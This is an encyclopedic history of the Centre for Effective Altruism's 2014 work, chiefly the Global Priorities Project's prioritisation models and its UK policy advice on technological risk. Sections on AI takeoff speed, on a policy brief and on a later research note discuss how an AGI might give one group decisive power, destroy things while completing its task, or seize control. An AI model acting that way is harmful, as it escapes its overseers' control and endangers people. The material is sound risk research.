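# The Centre for Effective Altruism in 2014: the Global Priorities Project, the Effective Altruism Forum and AI risk

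## The Centre for Effective Altruism at the start of 2014

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began in 2011 as an umbrella charity in Oxford, England. By 2014 it housed several small projects that aimed to find out how people could do the most good with their money, careers and influence, and to get more people to do it. Giving What We Can asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. 80,000 Hours gave career advice. Two newer projects got going that year: the Global Priorities Project (GPP), which compared the world's problems and advised government, and Effective Altruism Outreach (EA Outreach), which set out to make the ideas better known. In September volunteers and contractors opened a discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum, which at first belonged to no institution.

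GPP spent much of its time on catastrophic risks, including the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This was a departure for CEA, whose oldest project fought poverty, but a smaller one than it looks, because CEA's staff shared an office with researchers who had worked on such risks for years.

### The basic ideas

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the movement around that project. CEA's recruiting profile, CharityJob's *Centre for Effective Altruism*, added "the audacity to actually try" to evidence and reason. According to EA Forum's *Definition of effective altruism*, CEA later described effective altruism as both an intellectual project of working out how to benefit others as much as possible and a practical one of acting on the answers.

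Much of the early intellectual work compared similar options, such as one health charity with another. Cause prioritisation compares whole problem areas, such as global health and existential risk, by how much good extra effort in each would do. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the Global Priorities Project's lead researcher, did not much like the term. Katja Grace, who spoke to him in March 2014, noted in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* that it made some people think the subject was causation. He sometimes used "intervention areas" instead, but he had no better general term, and "cause prioritisation" remained in use.

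An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such risks are hard to compare with global health problems, because researchers can count malaria deaths and run field trials, but human extinction has never happened. One proposed source of existential risk is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to think and plan across all the domains that humans can. The worry is that people might build an AGI with the wrong aims and then be unable to stop it.

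### How the umbrella came about

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Ord's reasoning started from the calculation that an academic who went on living like a student could pay a charity to cure some 42,000 people of blindness over a lifetime, at about £24 each. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly started 80,000 Hours, which applied similar thinking to choosing a career.

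Both groups wanted to pay staff, which required a legal body. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, used old emails to reconstruct how that body got its name. Its working title was "High Impact Alliance". In December 2011 the directors and their colleagues, 17 people by MacAskill's possibly incomplete list, voted on 15 candidate names, including "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network". "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. The centre was meant to be only a legal entity that the public wouldn't hear about, and MacAskill thought "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on. The charity joined the official register on 20 November 2012, according to OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, which lists it under its later name.

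Because of this origin, each CEA project had its own staff and donors, and a small central team provided them all with office space, bookkeeping, legal help, fundraising support and charitable status. When raising money for 2017, CEA described its earlier self as "a collection of largely autonomous projects" that had grown without much coordination. It was explaining a reorganisation and so had some reason to emphasise the lack of coordination, but the accounts and job advertisements from 2014 fit the description.

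Two projects that began within the Centre for Effective Altruism had become separate organisations in the United States. According to the Centre's *About CEA* page, Giving What We Can incubated The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to the global poor, and 80,000 Hours incubated Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities.

New ideas went to the Special Projects team, which tried several things and then put more effort into whatever seemed to work. Niel Bowerman, the team's director, defended this approach in the comments on a December fundraising appeal, *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!*, recalling that 80,000 Hours had been in turn a campaigning movement, an online app, a community and a lecture series before it settled on career advice. GPP and EA Outreach both began in this team, and neither had a fixed form at the beginning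 of the year. Cotton-Barratt told Grace in March that most features of GPP were open to change after some early experiments, and that it had already moved away from policy a little to try other things.

### The Future of Humanity Institute next door

GPP was a joint venture with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. CEA and FHI shared offices in central Oxford, and FHI employees did some of GPP's work.

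This is the main reason AI risk was already familiar at CEA. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that the future could hold an enormous number of happy lives, an idea that led many in the movement to care about catastrophes that would prevent them. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a book on what might happen once machines far surpass human intelligence. When CEA advertised for staff that February, its example of prioritisation research was comparing work on AI risk with helping the global poor.

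Good Done Right, a conference held in Oxford in July, covered both subjects. The speakers included Bostrom, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit and Jeremy Lauer, a health researcher at the World Health Organization. Interests in the wider movement were also mixed. In the first survey of effective altruists, which opened in May 2014, 71 per cent of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54 per cent supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk, according to the EA Forum history. Respondents could choose as many causes as they liked, so the figures don't measure which causes they put first.

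### Who did the work

Five people recur throughout the year's documents, and most of them had more than one job.

Cotton-Barratt spent three quarters of his time on research for GPP. Bowerman ran Special Projects and at first split his time between GPP and outreach. He had earlier led outreach for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and had volunteered on energy and environment policy for Barack Obama. MacAskill, a co-founder of CEA, was preparing a book on effective altruism for publication in 2015. In May, Bowerman wrote in *Effective altruism outreach plans* that EA Outreach would be the main project for him and MacAskill over the next couple of years.

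Ord had first focused on poverty, but by 2014 he was also writing about existential risk. Nick Beckstead, a researcher at FHI, had finished his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in 2013. MacAskill, Ord, Beckstead and Bowerman had all voted on CEA's name in 2011. So there was little separation between the charity and the institute in practice, and a document from one often had authors from the other.

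### How small it was

GPP began in January 2014. In March, Cotton-Barratt estimated its staff at around one and a half full-time people, though Grace recorded his caveat that some of the meetings he was counting would have happened anyway under another label. The total for the year was lower, at about 14 person-months, or slightly more than one person working full time. Cotton-Barratt contributed nine of those months, and Bowerman perhaps two before he left the project in August. An intern worked for part of the summer, and other people at CEA and FHI contributed occasional hours.

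GPP's costs amounted to roughly one salary plus a share of rent and administration, and Cotton-Barratt said that it could not afford to hire anyone else. CEA's pay was low. In its finance report, 80,000 Hours (2014) gave a starting salary of £18,000 and estimated that a new employee cost about £21,000 in the first year. Based on those figures, GPP probably cost between £20,000 and £30,000 in 2014. This is an inference from two separate documents, not a figure from GPP's accounts, and it excludes whatever FHI paid.

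A total for CEA is harder to give. OpenCharities lists the charity's finances only from the year ending June 2021, when income was £18.7 million, and by then it was a very different organisation. For the earlier period there are fragments:

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| CEA's annual budget, as of early 2014 | about £300,000 |
| Money CEA received in its 2013 fundraising year | £340,000 |
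| 80,000 Hours' audited spending in 2014 | £119,326 |
| EA Outreach's fundraising target for 2015 | £139,000 |

The audited figure comes from 80,000 Hours (2015). If CEA as a whole spent roughly as much in 2014 as it had raised in 2013, then 80,000 Hours, with a core staff of about two, accounted for a third of that spending.

The new projects received a modest share of CEA's funds. About 11 per cent of an unrestricted gift to CEA in 2014 went to EA Outreach, and GPP, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can divided the rest. The 11 per cent does not apply to the whole budget, because donors could also earmark money for one project, and most donations to 80,000 Hours were earmarked. The two new projects also paid a modest share of the central team's costs. When they began to contribute, the share paid by 80,000 Hours fell only from about 50 to 45 per cent.

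Giving What We Can, meanwhile, grew from 391 members to more than 800 during the year, and the total they had pledged rose from $147 million to $344 million. It ended its review of the year by looking forward to more progress "towards eradicating extreme poverty". People who came across CEA in 2014 were far more likely to encounter Giving What We Can than a paper on existential risk.

### The year in dates

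The dates of the two conferences and the Forum's launch come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*, a volunteer compilation. Most of the other dates are the ones on the documents themselves.

- **January:** GPP begins work, and Giving What We Can opens a charitable trust.
- **21 February:** Bowerman (2014), in *Career opportunities in effective altruism outreach*, advertises for the new outreach team.
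- **16 March:** MacAskill announces the book.
- **24 March:** Grace interviews Cotton-Barratt about GPP.
- **2 May:** Bowerman publishes the outreach plans. GPP and FHI are preparing to launch a policy report on unprecedented technological risk.
- **June:** Giving What We Can holds its Weekend Away in Wales.
- **4 July:** Ord's essay on the timing of work against existential risk appears.
- **7–9 July:** Good Done Right meets at All Souls College, Oxford.
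- **2–3 August:** The Effective Altruism Summit takes place in San Francisco.
- **10 September:** The Effective Altruism Forum opens.
- **25 November:** Wiblin (2014), in *The Centre for Effective Altruism is hiring to fill five roles*, invites applications to CEA and expressions of interest in a GPP research fellowship.
- **4 December:** FHI publishes Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Cost-effectiveness of research*, an overview of work on that subject.
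- **December:** EA Outreach, about a month from running out of money, appeals for donations.

### What survives from 2014

The records of the year consist of theoretical models for comparing problems, policy documents, Bowerman's first-hand account of lobbying, posts and comments on the Forum, and EA Outreach's plans and appeals. Nearly all of this material comes from people who worked for CEA or FHI, and some of it was written to persuade donors. Grace's notes are a partial exception. She worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with AI risk, rather than for CEA, but she belonged to the same community, and her notes record what Cotton-Barratt told her.

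The published sources largely omit internal argument. In the December thread Peter Hurford, an active member of the movement, asked whether CEA was becoming a single point of failure. Bowerman agreed that the danger was real and mentioned a package of governance reforms, but would not describe it until the trustees had discussed it. Bowerman also admitted to generally preferring talking to writing. The account of lobbying had taken at least a day and a half to write, and Bowerman was not sure this was a better use of the time than fifteen one-hour conversations. GPP left some activities out of its published review of its work because they involved other people and it did not want to put those relationships at risk. Its dealings with officials are an obvious candidate for such omissions.

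## Models for comparing causes and timing work on AI risk

GPP needed a way to compare problems as different as malaria and machine superintelligence. When Grace interviewed Cotton-Barratt in March 2014, he favoured putting numbers on such comparisons where possible, because once someone has written a model down, other people can point to the part they think is wrong. He thought this improved the conversation even if the model was poor. But he thought it was sometimes better to admit that nobody knew how to model something, and to offer qualitative arguments, than to use a bad model. For the long-term effects of present actions, he thought the best available models might be worse than qualitative argument.

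He also listed ways quantification can go wrong. People leave factors out of a model without noticing, and pay too much attention to the factors they included just because they included them. They appear more confident to readers than they are, and fool themselves into thinking they have a formula for the answer. He added that many people are bad at this kind of work and that it takes a lot of time, but he still thought GPP should try it. In *Cause prioritization research*, an overview of the field from the same year, Grace found that researchers disagreed about how far to take quantification, and that GPP was more willing to pursue abstract questions than GiveWell Labs, a project that looked for promising causes for foundations.

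GPP's main abstract question, which arose from its policy report on new technologies, was how much research is worth if nobody knows how hard the problem is.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt set out an answer on 30 July in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples of such problems included building an economical fusion reactor, producing a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people could estimate its cost fairly well, whereas they don't know the cost of solving the other problems even to the nearest factor of ten. Funders still have to decide how much to spend on those problems, so they are already guessing implicitly at the difficulty.

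In the model, each problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Spending achieves nothing until the total reaches D, at which point the problem is solved. Nobody knows D, so the next step is to describe what someone who knows very little should believe about it.

If someone has no idea how hard a problem is, their beliefs about the spending needed to solve it should have the same shape whether they count in pounds or in millions of pounds. Only a power law has this property. If people have already spent z without success, they can rule out every amount below z, which leaves a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very large values. The chance that the next unit of spending solves the problem is then α/z, where α measures how thin the tail is. It is hard to say what α should be.

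Cotton-Barratt therefore suggested a simpler approximation, the log-uniform distribution. It gives every doubling the same probability, so D is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, the user picks a lower limit x and an upper limit y. Strictly, ignorance leads to a family of power laws, and the log-uniform distribution is the borderline case, with density proportional to 1/D. Cotton-Barratt thought the approximation would rarely be wrong by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range.

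With these limits, the chance of solving the problem by the time spending reaches z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Differentiating gives the chance from one more unit, as it looked before anyone started work: 1/(z ln(y/x)). If z units have already failed, the probability still in play is only ln(y/z) / ln(y/x). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

1 / (z ln(y/z)),

which matches the formula in the post. The logarithm changes slowly over most of the range, so marginal value falls roughly as one over the resources already spent.

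Here is an illustrative example. Suppose difficulty is log-uniform up to 10,000 units and the problem is still unsolved.

| Units already spent | Chance that 10 more units solve it | Chance that doubling the total solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 15.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 30.1% |

Between the first row and the second, the value of ten more units falls about fivefold rather than tenfold. This is partly because failure has moved the remaining probability closer to the upper limit, and partly because ten units is a large step for someone who has spent only ten, so returns diminish along the way. The last column rises because the model assumes that 10,000 units will certainly be enough, so each failure makes success within the remaining range look more likely. Under this assumption, someone who had spent 5,000 units without success would be certain to succeed by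 spending another 5,000, which few researchers would accept.

The post also covered cases where the approximation fails. A project may include a predictable amount of unavoidable work, or a slow but reliable method may cap its difficulty. People also often know that a solution isn't close, so they can rule out another $100 solving fusion this afternoon, whatever the formula gives.

One reader asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practise a Harry Potter levitation spell before it worked. He conceded that the model assumes the task is possible, and advised multiplying the result by the probability that it is. Another reader asked whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Without such evidence, the model only formalises ignorance about how hard a problem is. The December overview, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*,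 pointed to examples of roughly logarithmic returns, but these concerned whole research fields, not single problems.

### From formula to tool

A chance of success isn't yet a value. If somebody will probably solve a problem eventually, the main effect of extra money is to bring the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, worked out what this was worth. If the world spends R dollars a year on a problem, one more dollar brings the solution forward by about 1/R of a year. Assuming that funding grows steadily, that other funders don't react and that difficulty is log-uniform, the expected benefit of that dollar comes to roughly

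pB / (R ln(y/z)).

B is the yearly benefit of having a solution, and p is the probability of finding one by the time total spending has grown from z to y. The growth rate of funding cancels out.

The formula resembles an informal method that 80,000 Hours and the charity evaluator GiveWell already used, which rated causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. B stands for scale, 1/R for neglectedness and p/ln(y/z) for tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce that method and took the match as some evidence that it was sound. He also concluded from the logarithm that if a problem might be easy, even if it might also be extremely hard, errors about how hard it is don't matter very much.

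The same month he invited Forum readers to try the formula in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*. (A Fermi estimate is a quick calculation that uses rough guesses to get about the right order of magnitude.) Users had to supply R, B, p and the ratio y/z. For fusion he guessed $5 billion of resources a year, a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much as it had so far. This gave $22 of benefit for every dollar spent. If the ratio were 10,000 instead of 100, the result would only halve. If the yearly benefit were a hundred times smaller, the result would drop to 22 cents.

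So the tool's results change little if the difficulty estimate is wrong, but a lot if the other inputs are. For example, Cotton-Barratt's inputs for anti-ageing research imply a cost of about $114 for each extra year of healthy life, slightly worse than the best direct health programmes. His earlier estimate, for a conference talk, was a couple of orders of magnitude better, and he supposed that he must have been in a more optimistic mood. He wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was somewhere between the two.

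One reader asked about existential risk, where B might be nearly infinite. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was applying the framework to different ways of reducing such risks, but that comparing this work with other goods would need extra tools. The formula's structure also fits poorly, because it measures the value of getting a solution a year sooner, whereas with a dangerous technology what matters is whether the solution arrives before the technology does.

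### Fast and slow takeoff

*Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014), which GPP published on 13 August, centres on a deadline of this kind. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability in almost all areas. A fast takeoff might last months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which would be better and what to do about it. People had already argued a good deal about which was more likely.

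Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Safety researchers would have time to see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society once the issue looked imminent, perhaps matching or exceeding concern about climate change, and this might produce hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Finally, competitors would have time to catch up, so several groups would be more likely to end up with advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure this was good overall, but it would preserve more of the existing balance of power and make a failure in any one system matter less.

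It followed that people who can influence how AI develops should generally push towards a slow takeoff, but that people doing technical safety research today should generally focus on the possibility of a fast one, because it would leave little time for others to help.

The second conclusion applies the one-over-z rule again. Suppose a slow takeoff attracts a hundred times as much safety work as a fast one. An extra hour of work then does about a hundredth as much good in the slow scenario. If the stakes are equal and the hour is equally relevant to both scenarios, it is better spent on a fast takeoff as long as the probability of one is above about 1 per cent. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that it would be a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a general strategy, since the strategy may change how likely a fast takeoff is.

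Their example was neuromorphic AI, meaning AI modelled on the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than a system with a clear internal structure, so some people concerned with safety had opposed it. In a fast takeoff they would be right. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be slower to improve itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. If a slow takeoff is much better, Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote, "we should perhaps prefer neuromorphic approaches". They similarly worried that safety researchers who kept stressing the power of self-improving AI might encourage somebody to build it.

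In February 2017 a commenter asked whether the advice on technical research depended on how hard it is to align AI, that is, to make its aims match what people want. The commenter's concern was that if the problem is very hard, work on a fast takeoff may be hopeless, and an extra hour might do more good in a slow takeoff, where success is achievable. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this called for an adjustment, but a modest one. None of the arguments about the difficulty of alignment seemed very robust to him, so he preferred to spread his beliefs over a wide range of difficulties. On a logarithmic scale of total work, the chance of success might well rise fastest somewhere in the middle, but an extra hour is a much larger proportional increase when the total is small, so it can still do more good there. The reply is consistent with the July model and relies on the same main premise, which anyone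 with good evidence that alignment is very hard (or easy) could reject.

A different challenge comes from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough. It considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This timing is distinct from the speed of takeoff, but Forethought expects faster takeoffs if automation comes early. "Leverage" here means how much good a strategy would do if a given date turned out to be right, regardless of how likely that date is.

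Forethought accepts that early scenarios are more neglected. But later ones give people time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought also considers a factor that Cotton-Barratt and Ord left out, which is how good the future would be if AI did not seize control. It estimates that this value is 30 to 50 per cent higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because an early transition carries more risk of a few people gaining extreme power. The value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to one and a half points in the 2027 scenario.

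Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately pass this test. For donors, the middle scenario looks better. The 2014 advice therefore still more or less holds for the people it addressed, those doing technical work now, but it doesn't extend to everyone who wants to reduce the risk. The percentages are judgements used as inputs to a model.

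### When to do the work

GPP had published another essay on timing a month before the takeoff paper. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) started from the problem of nearsightedness, which is that people understand a threat less well the earlier they work on it. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that another risk was bigger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

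Some work is still more valuable when people do it early. Changing course is easier before a movement has gone far in the wrong direction, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting others could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because its steps must happen in sequence, though Ord was least certain about how much this mattered. Ord suggested that specific research done now might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. Ord therefore recommended more work on growth or direction over the next decade and more direct research in the decades after it, with exceptions for early research that helps to choose a direction, gain academic credibility or keep a movement going.

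The advice relied on Ord's estimate that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He inferred this from a survey of 174 experts, in which the median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among a group of leading AI researchers, the median was 2050.

A commenter replied the next day that this was the wrong way to use an uncertain date. If AI might arrive in 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen after the first 20, a researcher working now would contribute a much larger share of the total effort if AI arrives in 10 years. That is a reason to start direct work soon, even if the earlier date is unlikely.

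Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this objection into two models comparing work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The first model multiplied three ratios, which Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at FHI to estimate. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case as to the late one, and that the late case would receive 10 times as much work in total. The product, 3.3, favours the early case. The second model assumed that work today makes the field grow, so that a 1 per cent boost now is still a 1 per cent boost decades later. It gave a ratio of about 0.66, which favours the late case.

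Estimates of the inputs varied a lot, ranging from 1.4 to 30 for the last ratio in the first model. Using the lowest estimate for every input gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the result, and drew only the weak conclusion that researchers should perhaps pay more attention to early arrival.

Ord has since moved some way towards the commenter's view. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, he put the median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 years to 100. That is close to the old survey's date of 2040, though the definitions differ, but less than half as much time now remains. Ord now recommends that governments and academics hedge against early arrival, and accepts that the present neglect of safety makes direct work more valuable. But he suspects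 that people already working on AI risk have gone too far in this direction and undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results.

### Humans and animals

On 2 June the Global Priorities Project published *Human and animal interventions*, which set out the long-term argument that Cotton-Barratt had told Grace would be worth writing up. It contains no model. Some people had estimated that animal charities prevented far more suffering per pound than charities for humans. Cotton-Barratt didn't dispute the estimates, but thought they left out long-term effects. Healthy, educated people help their societies to develop, which benefits later generations, while giving a hen a better cage has no such lasting effect. He concluded that short-term benefits are a usable proxy for long-term benefits when the recipients are humans, but not when they are animals. To match the best human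 charities in the long run, an animal charity would have to change how people behave, for instance by spreading vegetarianism.

Commenters mostly criticized the first half of this. One argued that the far future depends on how safely and wisely humanity proceeds, not how fast, and that economic development might even increase the long-term risks. Others said that changing people's attitudes was precisely what animal advocates were trying to do, and that those changes could compound too. Cotton-Barratt answered that he had left open how strong the link between short-term and long-term human welfare was, and even whether it was positive or negative. That is a large concession, because short-term welfare is not much use as a proxy for choosing a charity if nobody knows whether improving it helps or harms long-term welfare. He also agreed that the piece was "neither novel nor thorough", and changed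 its title.

### Comparing AI risk with other causes

Models like these are useful for finding the assumptions that decide a ranking. The result in the takeoff paper depends on how much safety work other people will do later, and the fusion estimate depends much more on the size of the benefit than on the difficulty. None of these models can establish that AI risk is the best cause to work on. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models compared different kinds of work on existential risk with each other because he had no good way to weigh such work against more ordinary goods. In its review that year, the Global Priorities Project called the comparison between catastrophic risk and other areas a very valuable question that it had "not properly answered".

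It had made more progress on choosing between projects within AI safety, and this work attracted funding. In July 2015, *And the winners are* (Tegmark 2015) announced that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, would recommend grants to 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, were to provide about $7 million. The institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt at CEA to estimate quantities such as the likely dates of human-level AI and the harm done by nearsightedness, and to advise funders and policymakers on what to support.

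GPP also put a calculator on its website that summer, introduced in the post *How much does work in AI safety help the world*. Users entered the total existential risk from AI, the eventual size of the safety research community, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the community would prevent, and the calculator estimated the chance that one person's career would avert a catastrophe. Its makers expected the answer to be right to within a few orders of magnitude. They suggested a benchmark of 1 in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, so anyone whose estimate was much lower than that could probably find a better use for their share of influence over the future. An estimate above the benchmark doesn't put AI safety ahead of other causes, since they might exceed it by more.

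One commenter said that the calculator had replaced one number he was confused about with two others. It still reached many more people than the formula it was based on. The calculator had about 1,800 views, half of them from the blog Slate Star Codex, while few readers had contributed estimates to the December post. The Global Priorities Project attributed the difference to ease of use.

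## Advice to the UK government on technological risk

GPP's work on problems of unknown difficulty grew out of *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a twelve-page policy brief for officials and politicians that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published in September 2014. Its seven authors were Beckstead, Bostrom, Bowerman, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill, Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at both FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

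*Unprecedented Technological Risks* dealt with possible catastrophes from new technologies that have no track record to learn from. It argued that a government may act too late if it waits until a dangerous technology is almost ready. Its historical example was the atomic bomb, which the United States used only six years after Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it.

They discussed four technologies. Synthetic biology might allow terrorists to build a pathogen that is very lethal, spreads easily and takes a long time to cause symptoms. Geoengineering might allow one country to cool the planet without understanding the side effects. Distributed manufacturing, of which 3D printing is an early form, might allow people to make weapons at home, out of reach of government controls. The fourth was AGI.

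### What the report said about AI

The authors wrote that AGI existed "only in very primitive forms", but that the best supercomputers were approaching the computing power of the human brain. An AGI would have advantages over people, such as communicating faster and being easy for its makers to copy and edit. It might therefore advance quickly from roughly human level to something far more capable, the fast takeoff that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had discussed in August.

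Most of the passage is about power. People use general intelligence to plan, persuade, hack, invent and make money, so a country or group with a large enough lead in AGI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The passage also covers accidents during development. Existing AI systems sometimes completed their tasks in very unpredictable ways, and a system above human level might do something highly destructive if that would complete its task. The summary on the report's cover mentions only the first danger, perhaps because it was easier to explain to a government.

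The paper supported this with a 2012 survey of leading AI researchers, who put the chance that AGI able to do most human jobs would exist within two decades at 10 per cent, and by 2050 at 50 per cent. They thought a good outcome was most likely, but gave a 7 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" one.

### Why governments and markets do too little

The paper gave four reasons why no one had already dealt with such large risks. First, everyone benefits when one country reduces a global risk, so each country has an incentive to leave the work to others. Second, there are no past disasters to draw attention to the problem, and governments have to agree on how seriously to take it before they can cooperate. Third, regulation imposes visible costs on a few industries while its benefits are spread thinly, so most of the lobbying is against it. Fourth, many of the people who would benefit haven't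 been born, while politicians face an election every few years.

The paper also estimated what protection would be worth. It took gross world product to be $70 trillion a year and assumed no growth. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the present value of all future output is $70 trillion divided by 0.03, or about $2,300 trillion, which the paper rounded down to $2,000 trillion. It then assumed a 10 per cent chance over the next century, or about 0.1 per cent a year, of a catastrophe that would destroy a tenth of that value, or $200 trillion. The expected loss is therefore $200 billion a year.

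Because the inputs are multiplied, the result changes in proportion to each. A discount rate of 5 per cent would lower it to about $140 billion. The other two assumptions matter more, because they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The 10 per cent risk is based on somewhat higher estimates from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks. The paper simply assumed the loss of one tenth, which it called conservative. If both figures were 1 per cent, the result would be about $2 billion.

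The $200 billion is also the value of removing the whole risk. A policy that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth $2 billion a year, and the authors didn't estimate how much any of their proposals would achieve. But the figure leaves out human extinction, which they discussed separately, quoting Carl Sagan's estimate that extinction could prevent some 500 trillion future lives.

Many of the proposals would help governments learn more about the risks. Governments could pay scientists to report on dangers in their own fields, add these risks to official risk registers, or commission an independent review like the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. Other proposals would change how researchers work, such as an anonymous hotline for safety concerns and compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents. Longer-term proposals included screening orders for synthetic DNA,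 registering researchers in the most dangerous areas, and using prediction markets to give earlier warning. The only proposal specifically about AI was for governments to subsidise safe virtual environments in which developers could build and test new systems.

### The Chief Scientific Adviser's report

Beckstead and Ord, who had co-written the September report, were much more cautious in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), their chapter for the 2014 annual report of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The volume was about innovation, and they began with its benefits, noting that average income in the UK had risen more than sevenfold in 150 years and life expectancy had doubled.

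They then explained why they were more worried about technology than about asteroids or volcanoes. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out each century, the probability of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8 per cent, so the natural risk is probably lower than that. Applying the same argument to the 18,000 centuries that *Homo erectus* survived suggests a risk below about 1 in 5,000. (The chapter says the chance of surviving that long at a 1 in 5,000 risk is under 2 per cent, but it is 2.7 per cent, which makes little difference.) We have no similarly long record of surviving nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even.

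On AI, Beckstead and Ord used the same survey as the September report, but in much more detail. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that the overall effect on humanity would be extremely good and an 8 per cent chance that it would be extremely bad.

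These figures differ from those in the September report, which had "within two decades" instead of 2024, and 7 per cent instead of 8. Its footnote for the dates also cites a technical report from 2011, the year before the survey. The errors are small, but nobody seems to have checked the passage very carefully.

A bigger difference is that Beckstead and Ord gave several warnings against taking the estimates at face value, none of which appear in the September report. Only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied, and they might not be representative. They were experts in building AI, but not necessarily in forecasting its effects on society. Earlier predictions about AI had a mixed record, and the probabilities only measured personal confidence.

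Beckstead and Ord also described a different conclusion reached by a group of about 20 leading researchers, whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had brought together in 2009. Some of the group discussed the long-term risks. They were sceptical that AI would suddenly become far more intelligent or that people would lose control of it on a large scale, and they wanted to reassure the public. But they favoured more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave.

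Beckstead and Ord thought the panel had not shown that these worries were mistaken. It had given no reasons for its scepticism and had not invited anyone who was concerned. It also did not seem to represent the whole field, since the survey had found more concern and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, had begun to discuss AI publicly as a possible existential risk. The survey is weak evidence, because worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But Beckstead and Ord's argument required only that nobody could rule the risk out. They asked the government to investigate further and to include long-term risks from AI in its horizon-scanning, the routine search for future problems.

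The 2012 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers put the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### What happened in the meetings

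In addition to the written advice, Bowerman and colleagues from CEA and FHI had more than a dozen meetings with UK politicians, party advisers and civil servants over about a year. Bowerman later said that they had come up with hundreds of policy options for reducing poverty and animal suffering as well as the risk of extinction. He added that a rich country's government typically controls about a trillion dollars a year, so even a small change in how it spends the money could matter a lot.

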